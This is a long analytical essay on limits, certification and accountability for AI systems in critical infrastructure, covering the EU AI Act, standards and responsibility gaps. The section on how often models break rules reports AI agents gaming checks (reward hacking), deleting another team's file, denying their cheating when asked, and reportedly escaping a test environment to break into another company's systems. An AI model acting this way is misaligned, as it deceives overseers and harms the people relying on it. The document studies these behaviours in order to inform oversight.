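The third mechanism, abstention, lets a system decline to decide. The controller estimates how likely each set-point is to be right, and if the estimate falls below a threshold, an engineer decides instead. Until then, the previous set-point stays in force. Software that reads X-rays can work the same way, reporting the clear cases and leaving the others to a radiologist.

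The difficult choice is where to put the threshold. The controller makes 3,456 decisions a day, so 10,000 decisions take just under three days. Suppose that 121 of them are wrong, in the sense that an expert reviewing them later would have chosen differently. Suppose also that the errors are concentrated where confidence is low, as they should be if the estimates are any good:

| Confidence | Decisions | Errors |
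|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | 100 | 30 |
| 90 to 95% | 400 | 30 |
| 95 to 99% | 1,500 | 45 |
| 99% or more | 8,000 | 16 |

If an engineer needs three minutes for each case, the possible thresholds compare as follows:

| Refer cases below | Cases referred | Errors the system still makes | Engineer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 121 | None |
| 90% | 100 | 91 | 5 hours |
| 95% | 500 | 61 | 25 hours |
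| 99% | 2,000 | 16 | 100 hours |

Each step to a stricter threshold takes more referrals to remove one error from the system's decisions. The first step takes about three referrals per error, the second about 13 and the third about 33. The strictest threshold also creates 100 hours of work in less than 70 hours, which is more than one engineer could do.

These figures count only the system's errors, but engineers make mistakes as well. The system gets 3% of the 1,500 cases between 95% and 99% wrong, so referring them helps only if the engineer gets fewer than 3% wrong. If the engineer is wrong in 4% of all referred cases, a threshold of 95% leaves 81 errors in total (61 by the system and 20 by the engineer), while a threshold of 99% leaves 96. The stricter threshold is also more likely to tire the engineer.

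The main limitation of abstention is that it depends on the system's estimate of its own confidence. When the line sensor failed, the controller may well have been 99% confident, because raising the voltage after a low reading is usually correct. Burton and McDermid describe cases in which a system has no indication that its knowledge is incomplete as ontological uncertainty. They argue that resolving it takes measures external to the system, and a threshold on the controller's own confidence is internal.

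A system can refer decisions to people for reasons other than low confidence. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) describes an Italian project, Halo, that studies how to shift decisions from a system to people on ethical grounds. A grid company could likewise have its controller refer every decision that might interrupt a hospital's supply, however confident the controller was. That rule would catch some cases that a confidence threshold misses, but only the kinds that somebody had thought to list.

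### Rules that developers train into a model

The fourth mechanism trains the limit into the model. For the voltage controller, engineers could subtract points during training whenever it proposed a set-point above 113 kV, so that it learned to avoid such set-points. For a language model, developers write down how it should behave, then reward responses that fit the description or train it on examples that do. In both cases the model learns a tendency to keep to the limit, but it contains no line of code that an inspector could read to confirm that the rule is there.

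This matters more as companies start to use AI agents, language models that can operate software and carry out tasks on their own. Nobody can write a numerical range for most of what an agent does, so developers rely more on training, and some publish the behaviour they are aiming for.

OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers who build products on the models give directions within those boundaries, and users within what the developers allow. A "chain of command" sets out which instructions apply and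 how to resolve conflicts between them.

OpenAI also wants its models to use judgement in situations that their instructions do not cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The night of the blackout was such a situation. A system with good judgement might have noticed that its permitted settings were about to overload a line. But judgement is harder to test than a fixed rule, and an operator who allows it must accept that the system will sometimes do things nobody specified.

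These are aims, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and considers the old one solid. But he thinks many of the new examples have answers that several principles would give anyway, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the examples help least close to a limit, where guidance matters most.

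Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its AI models in September 2026. Its overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI, and it bars models from trying to evade human oversight, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that models also must not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

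The last of these is a trained counterpart to the grid's fallback, and it also requires something else to be ready to take over. An agent that stops work on a report at a limit leaves it unfinished, but when a voltage controller stops, twelve substations still need set-points. The rule is therefore safe there only if the company has also built the simple controller.

When Microsoft published the draft code, the company was not yet using it to train its models. It planned to consult the public, issue a revised version towards the end of 2026, and use that version to guide the models it develops from 2027. So far, the code is evidence of what Microsoft expects of its models, but it cannot explain how any existing model behaves.

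### How often recent models break the rules

Researchers who test compliance often look for reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The controller did something similar on the night of the blackout, when it satisfied every check but cut off several towns.

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 software environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up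 storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The table combines rates from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
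| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best of these models cheated in fewer than 1% of runs, so training can evidently get models to comply most of the time. But the worst rate is almost eighty times the best, and Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer learns little from the developer's name. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent doing a thousand such tasks a week would cheat about eight times a week. The scenarios are software tasks, however, so these figures don't measure failure rates for a power grid.

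Some cheating may also go uncounted. Efroni points out that detection usually relies on people or other AI models as judges, and both can be unreliable. He instead builds tasks in which a program can automatically recognise any use of a known loophole. Asking the model whether it cheated is not a good substitute. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

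Whether a model complies can also depend on its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, 33% cheated when the record was empty and they had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The figure was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

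So a company that has tested one agent alone cannot assume that ten working together will behave equally well. The effect can also carry over from one task to another. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. InternetUA mentions similar research by Anthropic in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. It also mentions the most prominent case outside an experiment, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

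### Which limits hold from outside

On the grid, the permitted range, the rate limit, the monitor and the fallback work from outside the controller. They remain effective regardless of what the controller has learned, as long as it cannot alter them and the monitor has its own measurements. A trained rule works only if the model is disposed to follow it. Abstention and the self-correcting loop fall in between, because people set the threshold but the system supplies the figure they compare with it. A badly calibrated controller can therefore stay above a confidence threshold for months while making poor decisions.

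Outside limits can also help with agents. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang reports a test in which researchers at Cogent, a security vendor, instructed five leading models to cheat. One fixed rule, applied from outside when a model tried to use a software tool, cut successful cheating by about 79%. A security vendor has an interest in such a result, and roughly a fifth of the cheating still succeeded, but the test was demanding because the models had been instructed to break the rules.

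The main weakness of outside limits is that somebody has to think of them and find a way to measure them, which is much easier for voltage than for a rule like "do nothing that the customer would object to". Autili and colleagues are trying to extend outside enforcement to such values in the EXOSOUL project. Its software stands between a person and the digital services they use, and blocks or adapts interactions that conflict with that person's ethical and privacy preferences. The project started more than ten years ago, which suggests that the problem is difficult.

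In a critical sector, it seems sensible to place a limit outside the system if breaching it could injure people, and to rely on the system's disposition only for what the outside limits don't cover. The two also require different evidence. An inspector can test the limiter by requesting 114 kV and checking that it rejects the request, and can read all of its code in an afternoon. To test a disposition, the inspector has to run the system many times in many situations. The result is a rate, like Gray Swan's, that describes one version of the model in the situations chosen for testing.

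## Non-determinism and certification: what can be approved in advance

A failure rate is useful to an approver only while the system in service still resembles the one tested. The water company's pump controller passed every test in its first winter and burst a main in its second year. Middleton and colleagues want new assurance standards that can deal with non-determinism, but people often use that word for several properties, some of which undermine advance approval much more than others.

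### Four properties that people run together

| Property | In the pump controller | What happens to earlier test results |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The same readings can lead to slightly different pressures | They still hold, as a rate |
| Opacity | Engineers cannot say why it chose a pressure | They hold, but only for situations like those in the tests |
| Learning after release | It adjusts to two ageing sensors | They describe an earlier version |
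| Changing environment | A new housing estate alters demand | They describe earlier conditions |

Of the four, only random variation is non-determinism in the strict sense, and it is the easiest to deal with. A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so an agent built on it may handle a request well one time and badly the next. A single test therefore proves little, but a tester can repeat it and count how often the agent fails. The provider can often switch off most of the randomness, which makes the tests repeatable but does not improve the answers.

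Measurements from 2026 suggest that agents can behave quite differently from run to run. A third of Vaid's agents cheated and the rest did not, even when they started from the same position, though differences between the underlying models may explain part of that. Gray Swan's averages tend to hide such variation. A model that cheats in 4% of runs over 25 scenarios might cheat in about one of every 25 runs of each scenario, or every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. A buyer whose work resembles that one scenario would want to know which. Gray Swan ran each variant only five times, which is too few to tell. Even if a model cheats in none of the five, its true cheating rate for that variant could be as high as 45%.

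Opacity also makes AI systems hard to test before approval. The European Commission gives it as a reason for having an AI Act, since it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision. Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, contrasts neural networks with conventional software for aircraft and nuclear power stations, where an engineer can trace any value in the program back to the requirement that produced it. This is generally impossible in a neural network. An engineer who understands a lift brake can test it with a few loads and calculate the rest, but a tester who doesn't understand the controller has only the results of the cases tested. Terrier points out that the range of possible situations is so large that it is hard even to define what share of them the tests cover.

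Opacity makes a system harder to approve, but mathematical proof can sometimes make approval possible, at least where somebody can specify precisely what the system should do. Terrier describes work on a learned collision-avoidance system for aircraft, where engineers can express the required behaviour mathematically, and a project on offshore drilling platforms that proved a safe operating domain for a system that handles broken anchor lines. However, a proof covers only the version that the engineers analysed, under the conditions they assumed.

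That restriction also applies to tests, which is why learning and a changing environment do the most harm. A test result covers only the system that was tested, in the conditions of the test. It no longer applies once the system has learned or its surroundings have changed, for example because a new housing estate was built. Both changes are forms of drift, and either can affect even a fully deterministic and transparent controller.

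### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the supplier tries the controller 3,000 times and sees no failure. If the chance of failure on each trial is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, a tester sets the upper limit at the value of *p* for which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left-hand side is close to e^(−*pn*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and for 3,000 clean trials it is 1 in 1,000. (For only five trials the approximation is too crude, and the exact equation gives the 45% mentioned above.)

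A company with 35 pumping stations, each of which needs a decision every five minutes, has about 10,000 actions a day. Its clean record of 3,000 trials is therefore compatible with ten failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. It also lets through a good many controllers that do fail:

| True failure rate | Failures a day | Chance of 3,000 clean trials |
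|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 3 or 4 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 74% |

A controller that fails once a day would pass this test about three times in four. Whether that matters depends on what counts as a failure. A burst main every day would be a disaster, but setting a slightly wasteful pressure ten times a day would be a nuisance, and a run-time monitor may catch the worse settings.

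The formula also gives a rough guide to how much testing a claim needs. To show that failures happen no more than once in a given period, the supplier needs about three times that period's worth of trials without a failure. For one failure a year, that means three years' worth, or some 11 million trials. If one trial fails, the supplier needs nearly five years' worth. A simulator can run millions of trials fairly quickly, but the result is then only as reliable as the simulator.

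All this assumes that the trials are independent, which they rarely are. The company's controller makes three thousand consecutive decisions in about seven hours, perhaps all on one mild night. If a hard frost would make the controller fail from dusk to dawn, each night is closer to one trial than to thousands. A hundred nights without a failure are then still consistent with a failure rate of 3%, or eleven nights a year.

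Drift can invalidate the bound entirely. Suppose the company tested in winter, and in the following summer one action in ten happens in conditions that the winter never produced, because the new estate waters its gardens. If the controller gets one in twenty of those actions wrong, it fails 50 times a day, five times the supposed maximum. Three million winter trials without a failure would have lowered the bound to one in a million but left the number of summer failures unchanged.

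### When a change needs a new approval

The AI Act requires a fresh assessment only after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee and that also affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If every change required a fresh assessment, learning systems would hardly be lawful.

Article 43(4) adds that, for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes. The European Union's July 2026 amendment rewrote the neighbouring paragraph of Article 43 but did not change either provision.

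A controller that its supplier retrains every month is a fair test of the rule. On the first of each month, the supplier trains a new version on the previous two years of data. The technical documentation sets out the schedule, the sources of data, the largest forecast error it will accept, and a test of 3,000 recorded situations that each version must pass before it goes into service. If a version fails, the old one stays. Over a year, four kinds of change might follow:

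| Month | Change | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Routine retraining makes forecasts slightly better | Determined in advance, so no new assessment |
| June | The supplier adds weather forecasts as an input, which the documentation does not mention | New assessment only if this affects compliance |
| September | Routine retraining produces a version that passes the test but has learned to raise the pressure at night in old districts | Open to dispute |
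| December | The company lets the controller decide which streets lose their supply in a drought | New purpose, so new assessment |

In September, the supplier followed its documented procedure exactly, but nobody foresaw the resulting behaviour. The supplier can argue that the procedure is all that anyone can determine in advance. Nobody knows what a model will learn from data that does not exist yet, so a stricter reading of Article 43(4) would leave it with nothing to cover.

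A regulator can answer that the provision refers to changes to the system *and its performance*. On that reading, the documentation has to set limits on the controller's behaviour, such as the highest night-time pressure in each district, and a version that exceeds them loses the protection. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a supplier could write "the system will learn from its data" and never need another assessment. It also gives the supplier a good reason to describe the limits in detail, since anything it leaves out may later count as unforeseen. But no court has yet ruled on the point, and the supplier makes the initial judgement itself.

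Monthly retraining also raises the chance of approving a bad version, since each version needs its own test. If every new version failed once in 1,000 actions, the 3,000-case test would wrongly pass each with a probability of 5%, and the chance of passing at least one over twelve months would be 46%. The supplier cannot safely reuse the same 3,000 situations either, because if it keeps adjusting the training until a version passes, the test gradually becomes part of the training.

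The definition has a larger gap when the environment changes around an unmodified system. If the supplier freezes the controller and the town grows, the test results become as outdated as they would after retraining, but Article 3(23) does not apply because nobody has modified the system. The Act leaves this case to risk management and monitoring after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for infrastructure systems begin.

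### Whether an agent that drifts can comply at all

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies these rules to AI agents and distinguishes three ways an agent's behaviour can change in use.

Adaptation that the provider foresaw, tested and documented is not a substantial modification. For example, an agent may choose from a documented list of tools, use what it read earlier in a session, or look up documents. Continuous learning, in which the agent updates its model from what happens in service, may be a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered it. The hardest case is emergent drift, in which an agent might find new ways to use its tools, build up a memory across sessions that gradually alters how it works, combine tools to do things outside its documented purpose, or develop ways around human oversight.

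Their argument about this last case runs as follows:

1. A provider of a high-risk system must be able to show that it still behaves within the bounds of its conformity assessment, and must detect when it doesn't.
2. If nobody can trace the agent's drift, the provider can do neither.
3. The agent therefore fails the Act's requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.
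4. Nobody may place it on the EU market.

They also think the problem extends beyond the AI Act. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, its handbook on EU product rules, treats a software update as creating a new product if the update changes the product's functions or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard changes or the risk grows, and someone makes the modified product available. The Commission wrote this test for separate updates, each with a date. An agent that changes slightly every day has no such date, and nobody makes it available again. Article 43(4) of the Act partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer keeps using the system, but it does not explain how to tell on which day a gradual change became substantial.

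Nannini and colleagues call their conclusion the current legal position, but the high-risk duties do not apply yet. For infrastructure, they apply from December 2027, so the argument is about what providers will be able to show from then on.

The conclusion Nannini and colleagues reach depends largely on the word "untraceable". Few people would want an agent running a water network if its provider could not tell how the agent had changed, so the question is how many agents are like that. Nannini and colleagues describe how to make drift traceable. The provider saves regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compares its behaviour with the baseline from the assessment, and sets thresholds that trigger a reassessment. This makes their conclusion closer to a design requirement than a ban. But they also report that there are no published methods yet for properly evaluating drift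 when several agents work together. They cite a study by Rath, which found that such drift is measurable but follows uneven paths that current monitoring is not designed to catch.

In the blackout on the regional grid, each set-point was permitted, and the harm came from the combination. This limits the argument a provider might make that drift inside an agent matters little if ordinary code outside it restricts what it can do. Nannini and colleagues would partly agree with the provider, because they want the agent's permissions enforced outside the model.

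A more persuasive objection is that the Act doesn't require certainty. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. A provider that samples its agent's behaviour and finds no sign of drift might reasonably claim to meet both. But sampling works well for common failures and badly for rare ones. Suppose a system causes one dangerous event a month on average. About one month in twelve will have three or more by chance alone. If drift then doubles the rate, two months in three will still have fewer than three. The company could operate at twice the assessed risk for a long time before anyone could distinguish the change from bad luck.

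Nannini and colleagues are probably right about agents that keep an open-ended memory and find their own tools, at least until better evaluation methods exist. Their argument is much weaker for a pump controller that outputs only a pressure, because its supplier can log all its decisions and replay them through an earlier version.

### Who carries out the assessment

No notified body assesses the pump controller, so its supplier would make all these judgements itself. The same applies to most other uses in Annex III, including law enforcement. Biometric systems are the one exception, but even their providers may assess their own systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards.

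Under this procedure, called internal control, the provider assesses its own AI system and need not show the result to anyone outside the company before sale. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

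There is a reasonable case for self-assessment. Suppliers know their systems best, and according to the Act's recitals, existing certifiers have little experience with AI outside regulated products. Self-assessment is described there as suitable for an initial phase, and the Commission can later require outside assessment for the other Annex III uses. A notified body that watched 3,000 trials without a failure would also know no more about the failure rate than the supplier does, though it would have less reason to choose easy trials.

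The European Union has tried to prevent a shortage of assessors for AI in regulated products. Bodies already notified under product laws, such as those that assess medical devices, may assess AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026 if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### The missing standards

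A provider that assesses itself needs something to assess against, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply it. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament's researchers record that the two organisations missed it, and then missed a second deadline in August 2025. Nannini and colleagues list seven main standards:

| Standard | Subject | Articles of the AI Act | Status in October 2026 |
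|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published and cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12 to 14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | 10 | In development |

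The finished standard, EN 18286, describes how organisations that provide AI systems in any sector should set up and maintain a quality management system, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission reviews whether each standard accurately reflects the law before citing it.

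EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation, not the behaviour of any particular system. A supplier that follows it has procedures for testing its controller, but gains no presumption that the controller is accurate or robust enough. That presumption would require prEN 18229-2, and until it is ready, no harmonised standard helps a supplier decide whether 3,000 trials without a failure are enough or three million are needed. The standards also depend on one another, so Nannini and colleagues warn that following one alone is not enough.

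Some suppliers may instead offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but this certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues add that ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with risks to the organisation that holds the certificate, whereas the European standard deals with risks to people outside the organisation, such as the householders.

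CEN and CENELEC announced what they called exceptional measures to speed up the work in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Those drafts can also go straight to publication after a favourable vote in the public enquiry. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. They had some grounds for concern, since the risk-management draft alone had drawn more than 400 requests for reconsideration. EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to citation. If the remaining standards take as long, any that appear at the end of December 2026 would not carry a presumption of conformity before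 spring 2027.

### What legal force a standard has

Private organisations write these standards, but the Court of Justice of the EU does not treat them as purely private documents. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder laid crushed stone under a youth centre in Dublin. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the builder sued the supplier. The stone came under a harmonised standard, and the Irish courts asked what it meant for the claim.

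The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so it can interpret one. But it also held that the presumption of conformity attached to the standard did not bind a national court deciding, under the ordinary law of sale, whether the stone was of merchantable quality. A water company could use the same reasoning against the supplier of its controller. The presumption helps the supplier with the authorities, but does not by itself settle whether the company got what it paid for. The law on duty of care separately determines how far compliance helps to prove that a supplier took proper care.

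If standards are part of the law, people ought to be able to read them, but CEN, CENELEC and their national members sell theirs and claim copyright. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because citizens need to be able to check whether a product meets the rules that apply to it.

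That judgment concerned finished standards, and for AI most of the important choices are still in drafts that outsiders cannot see. In July 2025, a complaint about this reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Published correspondence from the inquiry shows that the complainant had already asked the Commission about transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the committee. In the Ombudsman's opening letter, Anjinho (2025) asked the Commission about its part in monitoring the work. In a later letter, Anjinho (2026) cited a Court of Justice judgment of 5 March 2024, the date of *Public.Resource.Org*, and asked to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

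The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still called for more openness. The householders have an interest in the outcome, because deciding how much testing a standard requires also means deciding how much risk they should bear.

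### What a certifier owes to those who rely on it

Where a notified body does take part, people who never hired it may rely on its work. The leading example is the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical grade it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants before the French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had assessed PIP's quality system.

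Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed in 2012 and claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. Its inspectors had visited the implant factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, without examining the manufacturer's business records or ordering tests of the implants. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that the manufacturer was using the wrong silicone.

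In 2017, the Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The Court also accepted that notified bodies act to protect the patients who receive the device, and left national law to decide when patients can claim compensation from them.

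National courts then disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Patients with the same implant and certifier could therefore have quite different prospects, depending on where they sued. EU legislators have since tightened the rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

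PIP deceived its certifier, whereas a learning system can move away from what a certifier approved without anyone lying. But assessing a supplier's quality management does not show what its model has learned since, much as TÜV Rheinland's assessment of PIP's quality management did not show what was in the implants. If the courts apply *Schmitt* to AI, monitoring data that suggest drift would presumably count as evidence that obliges the notified body to act. A certifier that receives such data every month would find it harder to claim it did not know than one that visits by appointment.

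None of this helps the householders, because the supplier's own engineers assessed the pump controller and no notified body was involved. If the engineers assessed it carelessly, only the supplier and the water company can be held accountable.

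## Accountability: who must answer for what the system does

If the water company published everything the pump controller recorded on the night of the flood, the householders would know what happened but would still have nobody to question about it. Publishing the record provides transparency, but accountability requires more. The AI Act relies on accountability without defining it, as Constantino (2025) points out in *Accountable AI*. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

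Bovens was writing about the EU's own institutions, but the definition fits companies too. The forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional body or, less formally, the press. He includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only volunteering information. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still expose a failure that parliament then acts on.

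People often use "accountability" for several neighbouring ideas:

| Idea | Question | In the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | What brought the harm about? | The pressure the controller set, and an old main |
| Blame | Who did wrong without an excuse? | Perhaps an engineer who ignored an alarm |
| Transparency | Can outsiders see what happened? | The company publishes the log |
| Liability | Who has to pay? | The company, under section 209 |
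| Accountability | Who must explain, to whom, and with what at stake? | The company, to its regulator |

These can come apart. The company could owe compensation without having done anything wrong, and could pay it without explaining anything.

### How much of this a machine can do

The controller's log can show the sensor readings, the pressure the controller requested and which version of the model was running. This record is useful because without it a regulator may never get as far as asking why the controller acted as it did.

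Explaining what the system does is harder because the controller is opaque. An AI agent built on a language model can answer questions fluently, but its answers may be false, as the UK's testers found when they asked models about cheating.

Even a true explanation would not be a justification. To justify high pressure at night, someone has to defend putting old pipes at risk to save energy or keep distant taps running. If the controller made that trade-off, it did so because of how people trained it, and they are the ones who can defend the trade-off.

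The machine can't bear consequences in the relevant sense either. The company can retrain it or switch it off, but the machine has no job, money or reputation to lose. The actor therefore has to be a person or an organisation. The many candidates include the supplier's engineers, the company's data team and the manager who stopped staffing the control room at night. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can deal with it by holding to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member, or each individual according to what they did. Courts and regulators often choose the organisation, which spares them from working out who contributed what.

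### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in 2004 that for some actions of learning machines the search for a responsible person will fail. The argument of Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do, and this gives the operator control. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the user is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is.
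3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. Nobody can therefore justly bear responsibility for some of what it does.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

One of his examples is a vehicle on Mars that learns to judge terrain from its own experience and then drives into a hole. He points out that the operator gave no command to do so, and that the programmer can say the algorithm was sound and the vehicle relied on what it learned after landing. He adds that a system that learns by trial and error must make errors, so its designer cannot remove them all without stopping it from learning.

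Few people dispute the first premise. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two conditions, control and knowledge, which philosophers trace to Aristotle, but notes that negligent ignorance is no excuse. A supplier that never looked at its monitoring data could not defend itself by saying it did not know the controller had drifted.

The third premise is weaker because it generalises from particular outcomes to a kind of outcome. Nobody foresaw that the controller would set that pressure on that night. But a water engineer could have foreseen that a controller allowed to raise the pressure might one day raise it too far in an old district, and could have set a lower maximum there.

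Matthias writes in a footnote that a statistic about how well a machine usually performs does not help to settle who is responsible, because it does not guarantee against errors. That is fair if the question is who answers for one particular decision by the machine. But such a statistic does help to judge whether the company should have let the machine decide, because the company needed an estimate of how often it fails to make that choice responsibly.

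### The decision to deploy

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, reply to this kind of argument by listing the human decisions behind a failure. If an AI agent deletes a company's live database, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. They argue that the word "autonomous" hides these decisions. Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without step-by-step instructions, whereas philosophers who follow Kant use the word for the capacity to govern oneself by moral principles. A company that explains a failure by its system's autonomy can seem to have identified who was responsible without identifying anyone.

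Matthias concedes more of this than his conclusion suggests. In other footnotes he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without proper warnings, and that a society can knowingly accept the risks of an imperfect cancer test where no pathologist is available. The responsibility gap he describes therefore covers what the machine does on a given occasion, but not the decision to install it.

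In some cases, a real gap in responsibility remains. Suppose the water company had capped the pressure, tested the controller in every season and watched for drift, and a main still burst because of an interaction that no competent engineer would have expected. Nobody would deserve blame, but this also happens without AI. Matthias describes a remotely controlled vehicle lost in a Martian sandstorm, and accepts that no one is at fault and that society bears the loss. Learning systems may make such cases more common and harder to distinguish from carelessness. This claim is weaker than his, but still worrying.

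Even if no one were to blame, the company would still have to explain itself to the regulator. The regulator would have to question the company to find out that it had not been careless.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. The examples here apply their list to the water company:

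| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Every engineer involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The engineer on duty cannot tell a colleague why she accepted the controller's advice |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | A regulator relies on a private firm's software and cannot explain its own decision |
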